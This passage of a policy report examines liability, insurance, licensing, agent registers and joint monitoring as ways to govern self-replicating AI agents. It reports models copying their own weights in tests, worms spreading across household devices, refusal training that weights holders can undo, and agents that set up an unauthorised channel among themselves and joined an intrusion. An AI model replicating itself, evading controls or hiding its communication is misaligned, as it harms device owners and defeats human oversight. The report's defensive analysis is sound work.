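Under the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, an employer or other principal can be liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the person who acts for them. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) draws on this law to suggest a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Such a rule would clearly cover the web designer who gave an agent an open-ended order and never checked on it.

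Kolt warns against copying agency law too literally. Under its traditional rules, a principal who has less control over an agent is less likely to be liable for what the agent does, so people could escape liability by failing to supervise their software. This would be perverse for self-replicating agents, because a deployer who had lost all control of the copies would have the best defence.

Kolt proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. When an agent runs on a company's closed model, the provider often meets both criteria, because it can test the model, close accounts and pay damages. With an open-weight model, different people can meet each one. The agent's designer could have sandboxed it but may have few assets, while the model's developer may be rich but had no control over what the designer did.

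Herbosch thinks that existing tort law needs only targeted changes, because most of the difficulties have appeared before. Patients who sue their doctors also struggle to prove causation, since they might not have recovered even with good treatment. Some courts respond by compensating the patient for the lost chance of recovery. The same approach could help when a deployer's carelessness made a release more likely. If carelessness raised the risk of release from 3% to 5%, there is a 40% chance that it caused a given release. A victim who had to prove causation on the balance of probabilities would get nothing, but proportional compensation would cover 40% of the loss.

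Herbosch also argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which in the United States would bring strict liability. This could help if an agent began to copy itself because of a flaw in its training. It would do little about a model that works as designed and copies itself because a criminal told it to. The comparison with medicine is also limited, because people harmed by a self-replicating agent may not be able to identify who is responsible for it the way a patient can identify a doctor.

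### How far foreseeability should reach

Kolt doubts that liability for AI agents should be limited to foreseeable harm, because their behaviour is so hard to predict. Without this limit, deployers couldn't avoid paying by showing that nobody had foreseen the particular way their agent caused harm. Kolt attributes to the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey the objection that liability deters people efficiently only if they can predict what they will have to pay for. A hobbyist, for example, can't take precautions against a harm nobody has thought of.

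The dispute over foreseeability may matter less each year for self-replicating agents. Experimenters have published working examples of such agents, and agents have broken into real systems, so a deployer would struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee an agent with broad permissions doing the same. Courts could require only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of machines involved.

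A broader standard of foreseeability would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, who could become liable for any harm that millions of strangers cause with a model. They can't monitor those users or recall the model, and they may earn nothing from it. The threat of unlimited damages might stop companies from publishing models that defenders and researchers also use. However, developers have their last chance to prevent misuse when they decide whether to publish.

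A negligence rule based only on the developer's conduct before publishing the model would account for both points. Courts might consider whether the developer tested the model's ability to replicate and responded sensibly to the results. The Hawley–Murphy bill's standard of reasonable safeguards could work this way, but courts would have to decide whether training a model to refuse is a reasonable safeguard when anyone with the weights can undo that training.

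### Catastrophes, insurance and punitive damages

A worm could do more damage than any company or insurer could pay for, so a deployer would ignore any damage beyond its assets. Changing the rules on causation cannot solve this problem. In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts charge for this risk in smaller cases, by adding punitive damages when someone's AI system causes limited harm but could have caused a disaster.

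Suppose a catastrophic release would do $50 billion of damage and the deployer could pay only $1 billion. If there are about 1,000 small releases for every catastrophe, the deployer in each small release should owe an extra $49 million, to make up for the $49 billion that nobody could collect after the catastrophe. A deployer whose agent did $2 million of damage before someone stopped it would then owe $51 million. Over many cases, deployers would face the full expected cost of their actions.

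Courts would need to estimate the ratio of small releases to catastrophes, and there is no good data for this. If the true ratio were 100 to 1, the punitive damages should be $490 million rather than $49 million. Weil's proposal would also need a change of doctrine, because American law normally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's actual loss would be constitutional, and $49 million is more than 24 times the loss in this example. The Court has sometimes taken account of the harm that could have happened, which helps Weil's case. But even if the award were upheld, a deployer with $20 million could not pay it.

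Weil combines punitive damages with compulsory insurance. If deployers had to buy insurance before running a dangerous agent, victims could collect from the insurer, and the insurer could charge deployers less if they isolated their agents. Lower premiums encourage care only if the insurer can observe how careful each deployer is. Otherwise careful and careless deployers pay the same premium, and insurance removes the reason to take care.

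Rare disasters are also hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It can expect to pay about $10 million a year and would rarely pay more than $20 million. Now suppose each deployer has a one-in-a-million chance a year of a $10 billion claim. The expected payment is still $10 million a year, but premiums at that level would take 1,000 years to cover one claim. Insurers may also dispute whether a policy covers damage from a worm. After the NotPetya worm hit the drug company Merck, its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, and Merck had to go to court over about $1.4 billion. New Jersey courts sided with Merck.

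The nuclear industry offers a partial model. Under the US Price–Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor operator buys insurance, all operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, and the law caps their total liability. AI companies could form a similar pool, but anonymous hobbyists would not buy insurance or join, and they are harder to identify than the operators of a few reactors at known sites. Enforcing an insurance requirement would mean checking people's coverage before they could get a model or a processor, which is a form of licensing.

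### Immunity and contract

Some proposals would reduce liability in exchange for safety work. An early version of California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence against certain injury and property claims if an approved private body had certified their models. In return for this defence, companies might accept inspections they would otherwise resist, and inspectors, unlike courts, can find a weakness before it hurts anyone.

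If passing an audit protected developers from lawsuits, the people harmed would lose their right to sue without having any say in it. They would also depend on auditors who might compete for customers by being lenient. A weaker version would treat a good audit as evidence of reasonable care, but victims could still sue and show that the developer hid something or ignored the auditor's warnings. This would give developers less certainty about their liability.

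Sceptics of broad liability would leave more to contracts. A customer and a developer can decide in advance who pays if an agent fails, and they know more about its uses than a judge does. Courts could then keep tort law narrow, awarding compensation mainly for careless physical damage and deliberate intrusion. Another objection to broad liability comes from the legal scholar George Priest, who argued in 1987 that the growth of American tort liability had driven insurers out of some markets and left businesses and public services without cover.

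Contract law can't settle a claim between people who never dealt with each other, so it can help the dental practice only indirectly, if a hosting company makes its customers promise to contain their agents and to reimburse the hosting company for damage. The sceptics' more troubling point is that broad liability would fall mainly on defendants whom victims can find. A careful company with logs and a legal department might pay for its mistakes while an anonymous deployer pays nothing, and a company that fears lawsuits may be less willing to report an escape.

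A compensation fund could pay the victims of anonymous or bankrupt deployers. The EU's Product Liability Directive allows member states to set up such schemes for defective products, preferably without public money. If AI companies and device makers paid into the fund according to how often their products turned up in outbreaks, they would also have some reason to make those products safer. A flat levy on the industry would compensate victims just as well, but it wouldn't create this incentive because careless and careful companies would pay the same amount.

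## Licensing, registration and release thresholds

Damages do little to deter a deployer who has no money or whom nobody can identify, so governments may want to act before harm occurs. They could require a licence, which an official can refuse, or registration, which only records an agent and its owner. They could also set a release threshold, a level of tested ability above which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. AI companies have mostly set such thresholds for themselves.

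### When to regulate instead of waiting for lawsuits

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether regulators or private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need regulation as well.

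The person who deploys an AI agent knows its instructions and which passwords it holds, but finding out whether the underlying model can copy itself takes specialised tests, which a hobbyist is unlikely to run. A public body such as AISI could test each model once for everyone who uses it, although a better harness might later give the model abilities that the testers never saw.

Inability to pay is the best reason for regulation, because a regulator can require proper care even from a judgment-proof deployer.

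Shavell treats the chance that an injurer will escape a lawsuit as a reason to regulate rather than rely on liability. That reason is weaker for self-replicating agents. A factory whose victims can't trace their illness to it still has an address that an inspector can visit, but someone who runs an agent anonymously can avoid the inspector as easily as the court. Regulation therefore has to apply to someone else the government can find, such as the model's developer.

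Administrative costs are also a reason to regulate a small number of companies. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for each dollar that victims receive. But these costs arise only after harm, whereas a regulator has to examine many people who would never have caused any. Checking 10 million deployments at $200 each would cost $2 billion, while testing 50 leading models at $2 million each would cost $100 million.

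Liability and regulation can also work together. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) describes a situation where the regulator can't tell how dangerous each party is, and liability is too weak because some injurers escape suit or can't pay. In this model, using both is generally better than relying on one.

An example using the earlier risk curve shows why. Spending x million dollars on care leaves a 0.1e^(-x) chance of a release. Suppose a release would cause $100 million of harm if it came from one half of deployers and $1 billion if it came from the other half, and the regulator must set one minimum standard for all of them. The table gives the average expected cost to society per deployer, in millions of dollars, if the regulator picks the best available standard.

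| Share of the harm that deployers expect to pay | Liability alone | Standard alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 11.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If deployers expect to pay for half the harm they cause, the regulator can require them to spend $2.3 million on care. That is the right amount for the safer half of deployers, and the threat of damages will push the rest to spend $3.9 million. If they expect to pay for only 10%, as in the earlier illustration of a real lawsuit, liability adds nothing to a $4 million requirement. A licence therefore matters most where lawsuits are least likely to succeed.

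### What could need permission

A government could require permission at four points between the training of a model and the moment an agent built on it runs.

| What needs permission | Whom the rule reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | The few companies that can afford to | Developers of small models, and users of existing ones |
| Publishing weights | Developers who openly give models away | People who already have the weights, steal them or leak them |
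| Deploying an agent able to replicate | Businesses with a name to protect | Criminals, anonymous hobbyists, and people who don't know what their agent can do |
| Supplying computing power | Cloud companies and their customers | Agents on stolen or privately owned machines |

Training is the easiest stage to police, because training a large model takes thousands of processors in a building that is hard to hide. Laws usually define a large model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, while California's threshold is 10^26.

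These thresholds probably miss the models that have spread best in tests. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. If Qwen3.6-27B learned from 36 trillion tokens, the figure Alibaba gave for an earlier Qwen generation, its training took about 6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion, or 5.8 × 10^24, operations. That is below both thresholds, yet the model had the highest success rate of those that copied themselves in Air and colleagues' tests.

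Permission to publish weights could depend on a replication test instead of the model's size. Testers would have to anticipate what strangers might do with the model, for instance by first removing its refusals and giving it installation tools like those the Toronto team wrote. This is probably the most useful of the four points, since the copies that could run without a provider all used published weights.

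A licence to deploy is harder to define. Almost any agent that can run commands might be able to replicate if its model is good enough, so a rule based on ability would cover a lot of office software, while one based on intention would miss accidental copying. A compromise would be to require a licence before a deployer lets an agent start copies of itself on machines the deployer doesn't own or rent. Agents could still start authorised helpers without one. But the web designer in the earlier example would not have applied for a licence, having never meant the agent to copy itself.

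Cloud companies could check who their customers are, as banks do. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. This check makes it harder for an agent to rent a server under a false name, and it identifies a company that can switch the server off. It doesn't affect copies that run on computers they have broken into, such as those at a dental practice.

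### A register with an entry for every copy

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a register that ties every agent that does anything consequential to a responsible person or company. Each agent's entry links to contracts, written partly in code, that define the agent's authority. Before the agent acts, software called a legal interlock checks the act against those contracts and allows it, denies it or refers it to the responsible person.

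That person decides in advance whether the agent may copy itself, for what purpose, how many times and on which machines. When a permitted copy is created, it receives its own entry under its creator's and a credential, which is a digital proof of its authority. The credential can't give the copy more authority than its creator has. The contracts can also limit the copy's spending and make the responsible person liable for any copies created outside the rules.

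Suppose the web designer's agent is allowed to make three copies, all on one hosting company's servers, to handle a holiday sale. Each of those copies has a child entry. A fourth copy, on the dental practice's server, doesn't have one. If it tries to rent another server from a company that deals only with registered agents, the company turns it away. But nobody checked for a credential when the agent broke into the practice's server, or when the retired teacher received the false invoice.

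The responsible person can revoke an agent's authority, and a breach of the contracts or unregistered copying can also trigger revocation. Revocation invalidates the agent's credential and every credential derived from it, including those of all registered copies descended from it. The system notifies the interlocks of the companies the agent deals with directly, then updates the register.

A company that misses the revocation message can keep accepting an agent's credential until it expires. If credentials last a day, a revoked agent might keep trading with that company for up to a day. Ten-minute credentials would reduce this to ten minutes, but a million agents would then need 144 million renewals a day.

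Blycha and colleagues call revocation a legal "kill switch", but by itself it ends only the agent's authority. To stop the program, revocation has to trigger another control, such as software that isolates the agent. It also doesn't affect unregistered copies, which have no credential to cancel, so the proposal relies on banks, airlines and other businesses refusing to deal with them.

Having banks refuse unregistered agents could be quite effective, because banks already check customers' identities and an agent that earns money needs somewhere to keep it (though it could use cryptocurrency). Having hosting companies refuse them is less reliable. If 95 out of 100 companies turned unregistered agents away, a copy could still rent from the other five. It might also pose as a human customer, so the businesses would need a way to tell agents from people.

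Blycha and colleagues accept that their system wouldn't stop an open-weight model from copying itself onto machines outside it, and would only limit what the copy could obtain from participants. A worm that steals all its computing power wouldn't need to trade with them. They argue for registering agents from the outset, because the registered share falls as people deploy more unregistered agents. They plan to run simulations to measure how much harm the system would prevent.

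### Earlier proposals for identifying agents

Several researchers have proposed simpler identifiers. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes IDs that users and auditors could look up, as part of a system that would also trace actions to particular agents, shape how agents interact and deal with harmful actions. At the time, fewer than 20% of developers in an index of 67 agents had disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10% had reported an outside safety evaluation.

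Blycha and colleagues compare their register with several others, including a three-tier system proposed by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records its purpose, its deployer and the data it may use, in return for some legal protection. Full registration requires the deployer to post a bond, which is money set aside to pay claims. A $10,000 bond would have covered the dental practice's losses even if the designer had gone bankrupt, but it would cover very little of the damage from a large outbreak.

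Avishka Wickramaratna, writing for the cryptocurrency company Ledger, proposes that each registered agent have a set of permissions, such as spending limits and an expiry date, and that a blockchain record its actions. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems, but most agents probably fall outside the uses the Act lists as high-risk.

How a register handles copies matters more than which database it uses. If every copy carries its parent's identifier, an investigator can't tell which one did the damage, and blocking the identifier also blocks the harmless copies. If each copy gets a new identifier with no link to its parent's, an agent can escape a block by copying itself. Child entries avoid both problems by giving each copy its own identifier and recording its parent.

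### How company thresholds changed

In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for developing dangerous models, made replication one of two triggers for stricter safeguards (Anthropic, 2023). If a model had a 50% success rate on a list of tasks related to replication, Anthropic had to make the model's weights hard for criminals to steal. The company also promised to pause training before a model became too capable for the security in place.

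In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the trigger with a checkpoint that would lead to more tests and faster preparation, but not automatically to stricter safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company made the change because it had decided that replication abilities at the original level didn't require the stricter standard. It had set the original threshold to have one in place while it learned more about the threats.

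*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic had not explained the change or committed to any particular action at the checkpoint. The objection is partly right, since the changelog gives Anthropic's conclusion without the evidence, but Anthropic did attach some actions to the checkpoint. In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model reaches the checkpoint by completing a wide range of software tasks that would take a person two to eight hours. By then, Anthropic would aim to be close to meeting the stricter security standard, report on its progress and begin further tests. That passage mentions replication only as an example of an ability that might deserve similar attention.

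Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as rewritten in February 2026, has no separate threshold for replication. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and the automation of research. Version 3.4, from July 2026, keeps these categories but changes some of the wording. The sabotage category might cover a Claude model that escaped from Anthropic, but it wasn't designed for a small open-weight model that a stranger releases.

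The rewrite also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company reasoned that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of AI development. This free-rider problem limits how much a voluntary threshold can achieve.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, included replication in a tracked risk category called model autonomy. A model that could survive and replicate in the real world, with human help only at the start, would count as high risk, and OpenAI would not deploy it until safeguards had reduced the risk. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved replication to a list of research categories, which could pose risks of severe harm but don't yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz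 criticised defending only against threats that one can describe in detail, and thought this approach especially unsuitable for replication.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes loss of control as one of four areas with their own risk tiers, alongside cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The EU's code of practice singles out the same four, so regulation probably influenced the list.

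The demotions make more sense given how much damage these policies were meant to prevent. In 2023, Anthropic defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A worm that caused $10 billion in damage, as NotPetya did, would fall far short of that. A company could therefore reasonably decide that replication alone wasn't catastrophic and still leave third parties exposed to very large losses.

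The decision may also have suited the models of 2024 better than those of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, which did far better than its predecessors in Air and colleagues' tests, came out in the same month as the rewritten policy.

Outsiders have little power to enforce these policies. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal and changed the rules. After OpenAI's models hacked another company in July 2026, Nolan reported that safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed one of its own red lines.

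### A scientific red line and the laws so far

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their statement set a red line against any AI system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They also urged governments to register powerful models and large training runs.

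On a strict reading, models have already crossed this red line. Qwen3.6-27B made three copies in succession after a single prompt, and nobody approved the second or third individually. On a looser reading, the researchers approved the whole chain when they wrote the prompt. That reading would give third parties little protection, because a criminal who launches a worm also approves of its copies. A law based on the red line would protect third parties better if it also required permission from the owner of each machine.

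The main laws and proposals deal with loss of control more than with replication itself.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Is permission needed before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it, report certain incidents | No |
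| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers, much as in California | Similar, with 72 hours to report an incident | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | Providers that sign it and whose models pose systemic risk | Assess the risk of losing control, and hold a model back if the risk is unacceptable | No, but the European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
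| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill of 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Submit models to federal testing | In effect, yes |

Under SB 53, a model evading the control of its developer or user is a catastrophic risk only if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. If an agent spread to dental practices across California and cost them $900 million without hurting anyone, it would meet neither test. The developer might still have to report the incident if the model had deceived the company to get past its controls.

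The EU comes closest to addressing replication directly. The preamble to the AI Act mentions models that make copies of themselves, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists self-replication as one way people could lose control of a model. Companies don't have to sign the code, but the Act's duties apply to them anyway, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026. Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt a developer from these duties if the model poses a systemic risk.

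Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would stop developers from deploying their largest models unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, which would examine the likelihood of a loss of control. A developer that deployed a model anyway would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The Hawley–Murphy and Trahan bills of autumn 2026 rely on liability instead.

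Small open-weight models largely fall outside all four rules, because each rule depends on how much computing was used in training. The EU can respond most flexibly, since the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk if its abilities or reach justify it.

### Weights already public and deployers abroad

A licensing law can't recall Qwen3.6-27B from everyone who has downloaded it. Public model libraries could remove it, which would hinder agents that download the weights from there, but most of the successful agents in Air and colleagues' tests carried the weights with them.

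A law could still limit the danger from future models. Suppose owners improve their defences until Qwen3.6-27B succeeds in 20% of its attempts instead of 33%. With four attempts per copy, its reproduction number would fall from 1.32 to 0.8, and outbreaks would die out. If a developer then published a model that succeeded in 60% of its attempts against the same defences, that model's reproduction number would be 2.4. Preventing its publication would be worthwhile even though the older model remained available. The benefit would be smaller if people kept improving the older model's harness.

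Foreign developers are a more serious problem. Alibaba, a Chinese company, made every model that copied its own weights in Air and colleagues' tests, so an American licensing requirement for publishing models would not have affected any of them. The EU can regulate models that companies offer in Europe, but people can easily download model files from other countries, so the unilateralist's curse applies to countries too.

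National rules can still reduce accidental releases at home. If 80% of the deployers who might accidentally release an agent lived in countries with licensing, and licensing halved their risk, there would be 40% fewer such releases. But the United States and China would both have to take part for restrictions on publication to be effective. Scientists from both countries signed the IDAIS statement, which is modest evidence that agreement is possible, but they could not bind their governments.

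### Regulatory capture and harmless agents

Large companies sometimes welcome licensing because it burdens smaller rivals more than it burdens them. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and suggested testing them for abilities such as self-replication. Critics suspected that OpenAI, as a market leader, wanted to keep out competitors. A $2 million test would cost 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, and 50% for a start-up that brings in $4 million.

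In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that independent bodies decide which developers must justify the safety of their models, and that these bodies spare smaller developers unnecessary work. This would reduce the advantage of large companies, but a blanket exemption for small developers would be a mistake for self-replicating agents, because small models can run on far more machines. A basic replication test need not be expensive. At the rental prices in Air and colleagues' study, 48 one-hour runs would cost less than $200 in computing, even if each needed two servers. Staff and a secure network would cost more, but a public laboratory could provide both.

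Regulators can also come to depend on the companies they oversee, which employ many of the people who understand the technology. Published pass marks would make favouritism easier to spot. Blycha and colleagues want whoever runs their register to be independent of every AI operator and to owe duties to a court or regulator. Nooriam, the company that developed their protocols, controls them for now, so a government that adopted the system would still depend on a private supplier.

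Most agents will never escape, but their owners would bear much of the cost of licensing. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million agents would escape in a year. Reviewing every agent at $200 each would cost $2 billion, so even if the reviews prevented every escape, they would be worthwhile only if the average escape did more than $2 million of damage. If registration cost $2 per agent and prevented a tenth of the escapes, it would break even if the average escape did $200,000 of damage. This favours a cheap register for most agents and a full licence only for the few that have authority to copy themselves onto other people's machines.

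Some harmless projects would have to change their design. Automaton's agents are supposed to run without a human in charge, but Blycha and colleagues' register requires a responsible person for each entry. Somebody would have to accept liability for an agent that could keep running after they lost interest in it. That may be a reasonable requirement for protecting strangers, but Automaton could not continue in its original form.

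Restrictions on publishing weights may also conflict with the right to free speech in the United States. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that the government couldn't require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. Model weights are less obviously speech because people can't read them, but a developer could make a similar argument.

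Security researchers need to build replicating agents to learn how to stop them, and slow licensing could put researchers behind criminals, who won't apply for licences. A regulator could instead approve in advance any experiment on an isolated network, provided that someone independent checks the isolation before the agent first runs. Such a check might have caught the mistake in Anthropic's tests that were supposed to be offline.

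## Shared monitoring and joint response

Licences and lawsuits apply to people, so neither removes a copy already running on a stranger's server. Someone has to notice the copy, warn the owners of similar machines and remove it. No single organisation sees enough of the internet to do all of this, so defenders have to share what they find and agree in advance who may act on it.

### From detection to removal

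| Step | What it involves | Who could do it | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Noticing a copy or its traffic | Internet providers, hosting companies, security companies | Their customers |
| Reporting | Sending the evidence to a body that can pass it on | Whoever finds the copy, or the deployer who lost it | The reporter, who also risks bad publicity |
| Attribution | Working out which model and deployer are behind it | Security companies, model developers, police | Mostly governments |
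| Warning | Telling owners how the agent gets in and how to recognise it | National response teams | Governments |
| Isolation | Cutting infected machines off from others | Internet providers, hosting companies | The providers |
| Removal | Deleting the copy and closing the hole it used | Owners, device makers, sometimes police | Owners, unless the maker or the state steps in |

Zhou and Freeman warn of an outbreak in which a small model spreads between Android TV boxes. *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), an account of their study by the security firm Red Code, lists the signs defenders should look for. These include large transfers of model files, unexpected connections between devices, unauthorised software, household devices that run a model for hours, and unusual use of Android Debug Bridge, a tool for controlling an Android device from another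 computer. Android Debug Bridge was the open connection in the tests.

Red Code also suggests honeypots, which are decoy devices set up only to attract attacks. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact one, so false alarms are rare, and defenders get a copy of the files of any worm that enters. If one reachable device in 1,000 were a decoy and copies chose targets at random, at least one of the first 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of hitting a decoy. Among two million vulnerable boxes, that would take about 2,000 decoys, which would cost $110,000 at $55 each. One company or government could easily afford that on everyone's behalf.

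Ordinary traffic is harder to monitor. Arntz (2026) notes in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* that large transfers and sustained communication between devices could reveal a worm. But a model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to four bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes, roughly the size of a film, so a TV box that receives that much data looks normal. Sending it to another box is unusual, but if both boxes are in the same home, the transfer is visible only at the home's router.

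False alarms also matter more when few devices are infected. Suppose a provider monitors 10 million boxes, of which 1,000 are infected, and its alarm detects 99% of those but also goes off for 0.1% of healthy boxes. It would flag 990 infected boxes and about 10,000 healthy ones, so isolating every flagged box would cut off about ten unaffected households for each infected one. Requiring a second, independent sign with the same error rates would reduce the false alarms to about ten.

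Defenders can block a worm without knowing who released it, so attribution can wait. The worm's weights would usually match a public file, which identifies the developer but not the deployer. The developer of a closed model could do little to help. Guan and colleagues point out that refusals and usage limits on commercial platforms don't affect a worm that never uses those platforms. Red Code reports that letting the small model consult Anthropic's much stronger Opus 4.8 made no measurable difference in Zhou and Freeman's tests. Cutting off such help might therefore not slow a worm.

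Internet providers have little reason to pay for quarantining boxes, because most of the benefit would go to people the boxes would have attacked. If every quarantined box led to one $20 call to customer support, isolating two million boxes would cost providers $40 million. Owners could also do more. Arntz advises them to install updates, buy from makers that provide updates and avoid unofficial app stores. The advice is sound, but if a box's maker has never issued an update, the owner can only unplug it.

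### How much time a slow worm leaves

In 2003 the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds and infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes, before anyone could respond. Zhou and Freeman expect an AI worm on household devices to take days to double. They estimate in Red Code that preparing devices to run a model would take 28–51 hours if Qwen3.5-9B did the work and 71–150 hours if the larger Gemma 4 did. A provider that spotted the first transfer and isolated the device within a day could therefore stop a new copy before it started working.

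If the worm doubles every three days, as assumed earlier, a single release becomes about 1,000 copies in 30 days. Suppose a honeypot catches it at that point. If defenders need nine more days to analyse it, warn people and agree on a response, they will face about 8,000 copies, or about a million if they need 30 more days.

They then have to remove copies faster than new ones appear. To halve the population every three days, they would have to remove the typical copy within about 2.2 days of its arrival. At that pace, clearing 8,000 copies would take about 39 days and clearing a million about 60, provided the owners also closed the holes that would let the worm return. A faster worm would leave much less time to respond. If copies doubled every day, 1,000 copies would grow to about half a million during nine days of discussion.

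A worm like this may not appear when predicted. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whom Arntz cites, considers people who use AI to improve their attacks a bigger threat at present than rogue AI. This affects how to spend the money more than whether to spend it. Criminals already use hijacked TV boxes to hide the source of their traffic, as in the BADBOX 2.0 botnet. Decoys and traffic monitoring would help against those botnets too.

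### What CERT achieved

When the Morris worm struck in 1988, administrators had no central organisation to call. Some disconnected their machines from the network to protect them and so missed the emails explaining how to stop the worm. Within weeks, the US defence research agency DARPA paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up CERT, which took reports at any hour, worked with software makers on fixes and published warnings.

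CERT recorded 6 incidents in 1988, 132 in 1989 and 137,529 in 2003. It then stopped publishing the count because automated attacks had become so common that the count was of little use. Other countries and companies set up similar teams, and some of these teams formed a network called FIRST in 1990, after they had coordinated badly in responding to another worm. FIRST now has more than 700 member teams.

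CERT's growth suggests that people found it useful, but it is weaker evidence that CERT made the internet safer, because nobody can count the outbreaks its warnings prevented. CERT could not make anyone install a fix, and worms such as Blaster and WannaCry later spread through flaws that software makers had already patched. Critics complained that CERT withheld reports of flaws while it waited for software makers to respond. In 2000 it adopted a policy of publishing most flaws after 45 days, whether or not a fix was ready. CERT did a lot for reporting and warning but left isolation and removal to others.

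### Holding Conficker back

The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, was a test of whether volunteers could handle isolation. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier and infected millions of machines. Each day, every infected machine calculated the same list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. The worm's creators needed to register only one of those addresses to control the machines.

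Researchers worked out how the worm calculated its list of addresses and began registering them first. One of the researchers, Rick Wesson, initially paid for this himself. In February 2009, Microsoft announced a coalition of security companies, universities and the organisations that run internet addresses. It became known as the Conficker Working Group. The worm's creators responded with a version that, from April 1, would choose from 50,000 addresses a day across more than 100 national and other domains. The group had a few weeks to persuade registries around the world to block these addresses, and most agreed.

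The US Department of Homeland Security later funded a review of the group's work, which drew on members' accounts. Members considered their greatest success to be keeping the botnet's creators from taking control of it. Their greatest failure, in their view, was being unable to clean the infected machines, millions of which were still infected when the review came out in 2011. The success was incomplete, because the newest version of the malware could pass updates directly between infected machines. In April 2009 its creators used this route to install spam software and a fake antivirus program.

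In 2015, Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten of Delft University of Technology found that nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker, six years after the group had neutralised it. National centres that helped people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Some internet providers may have decided that a botnet no one controlled wasn't worth the effort.

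Conficker needed orders from its creators, so blocking those orders made the infected machines much less dangerous. An AI worm that carries its own model and instructions can keep running without outside orders. Defenders would therefore have to clean the infected machines, which the Conficker Working Group failed to do.

### Reports that stay inside companies

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, examines who can act when agents from different organisations interact. A company can stop every agent on its own systems. Organisations that share a marketplace can agree to report incidents to one another, keep compatible signed records and prepare a joint response plan. Nobody has the authority to order a shutdown on the open internet.

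Reid and colleagues place rogue replication in that last setting. A company may believe it has switched off all its agents while a "shadow population" of copies keeps running. The company can reduce the risk by limiting the number of copies and their spending, or by using a less capable model, but these controls no longer work on copies outside its systems.

One gap they identify is that companies discover incidents internally and don't share their findings. OpenAI's July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face shows how much an outsider can miss. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts that about 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the intrusion. Hugging Face could study the attacks on its own servers, but the messages were on OpenAI's side. An investigator would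 need both sets of records to understand the whole incident.

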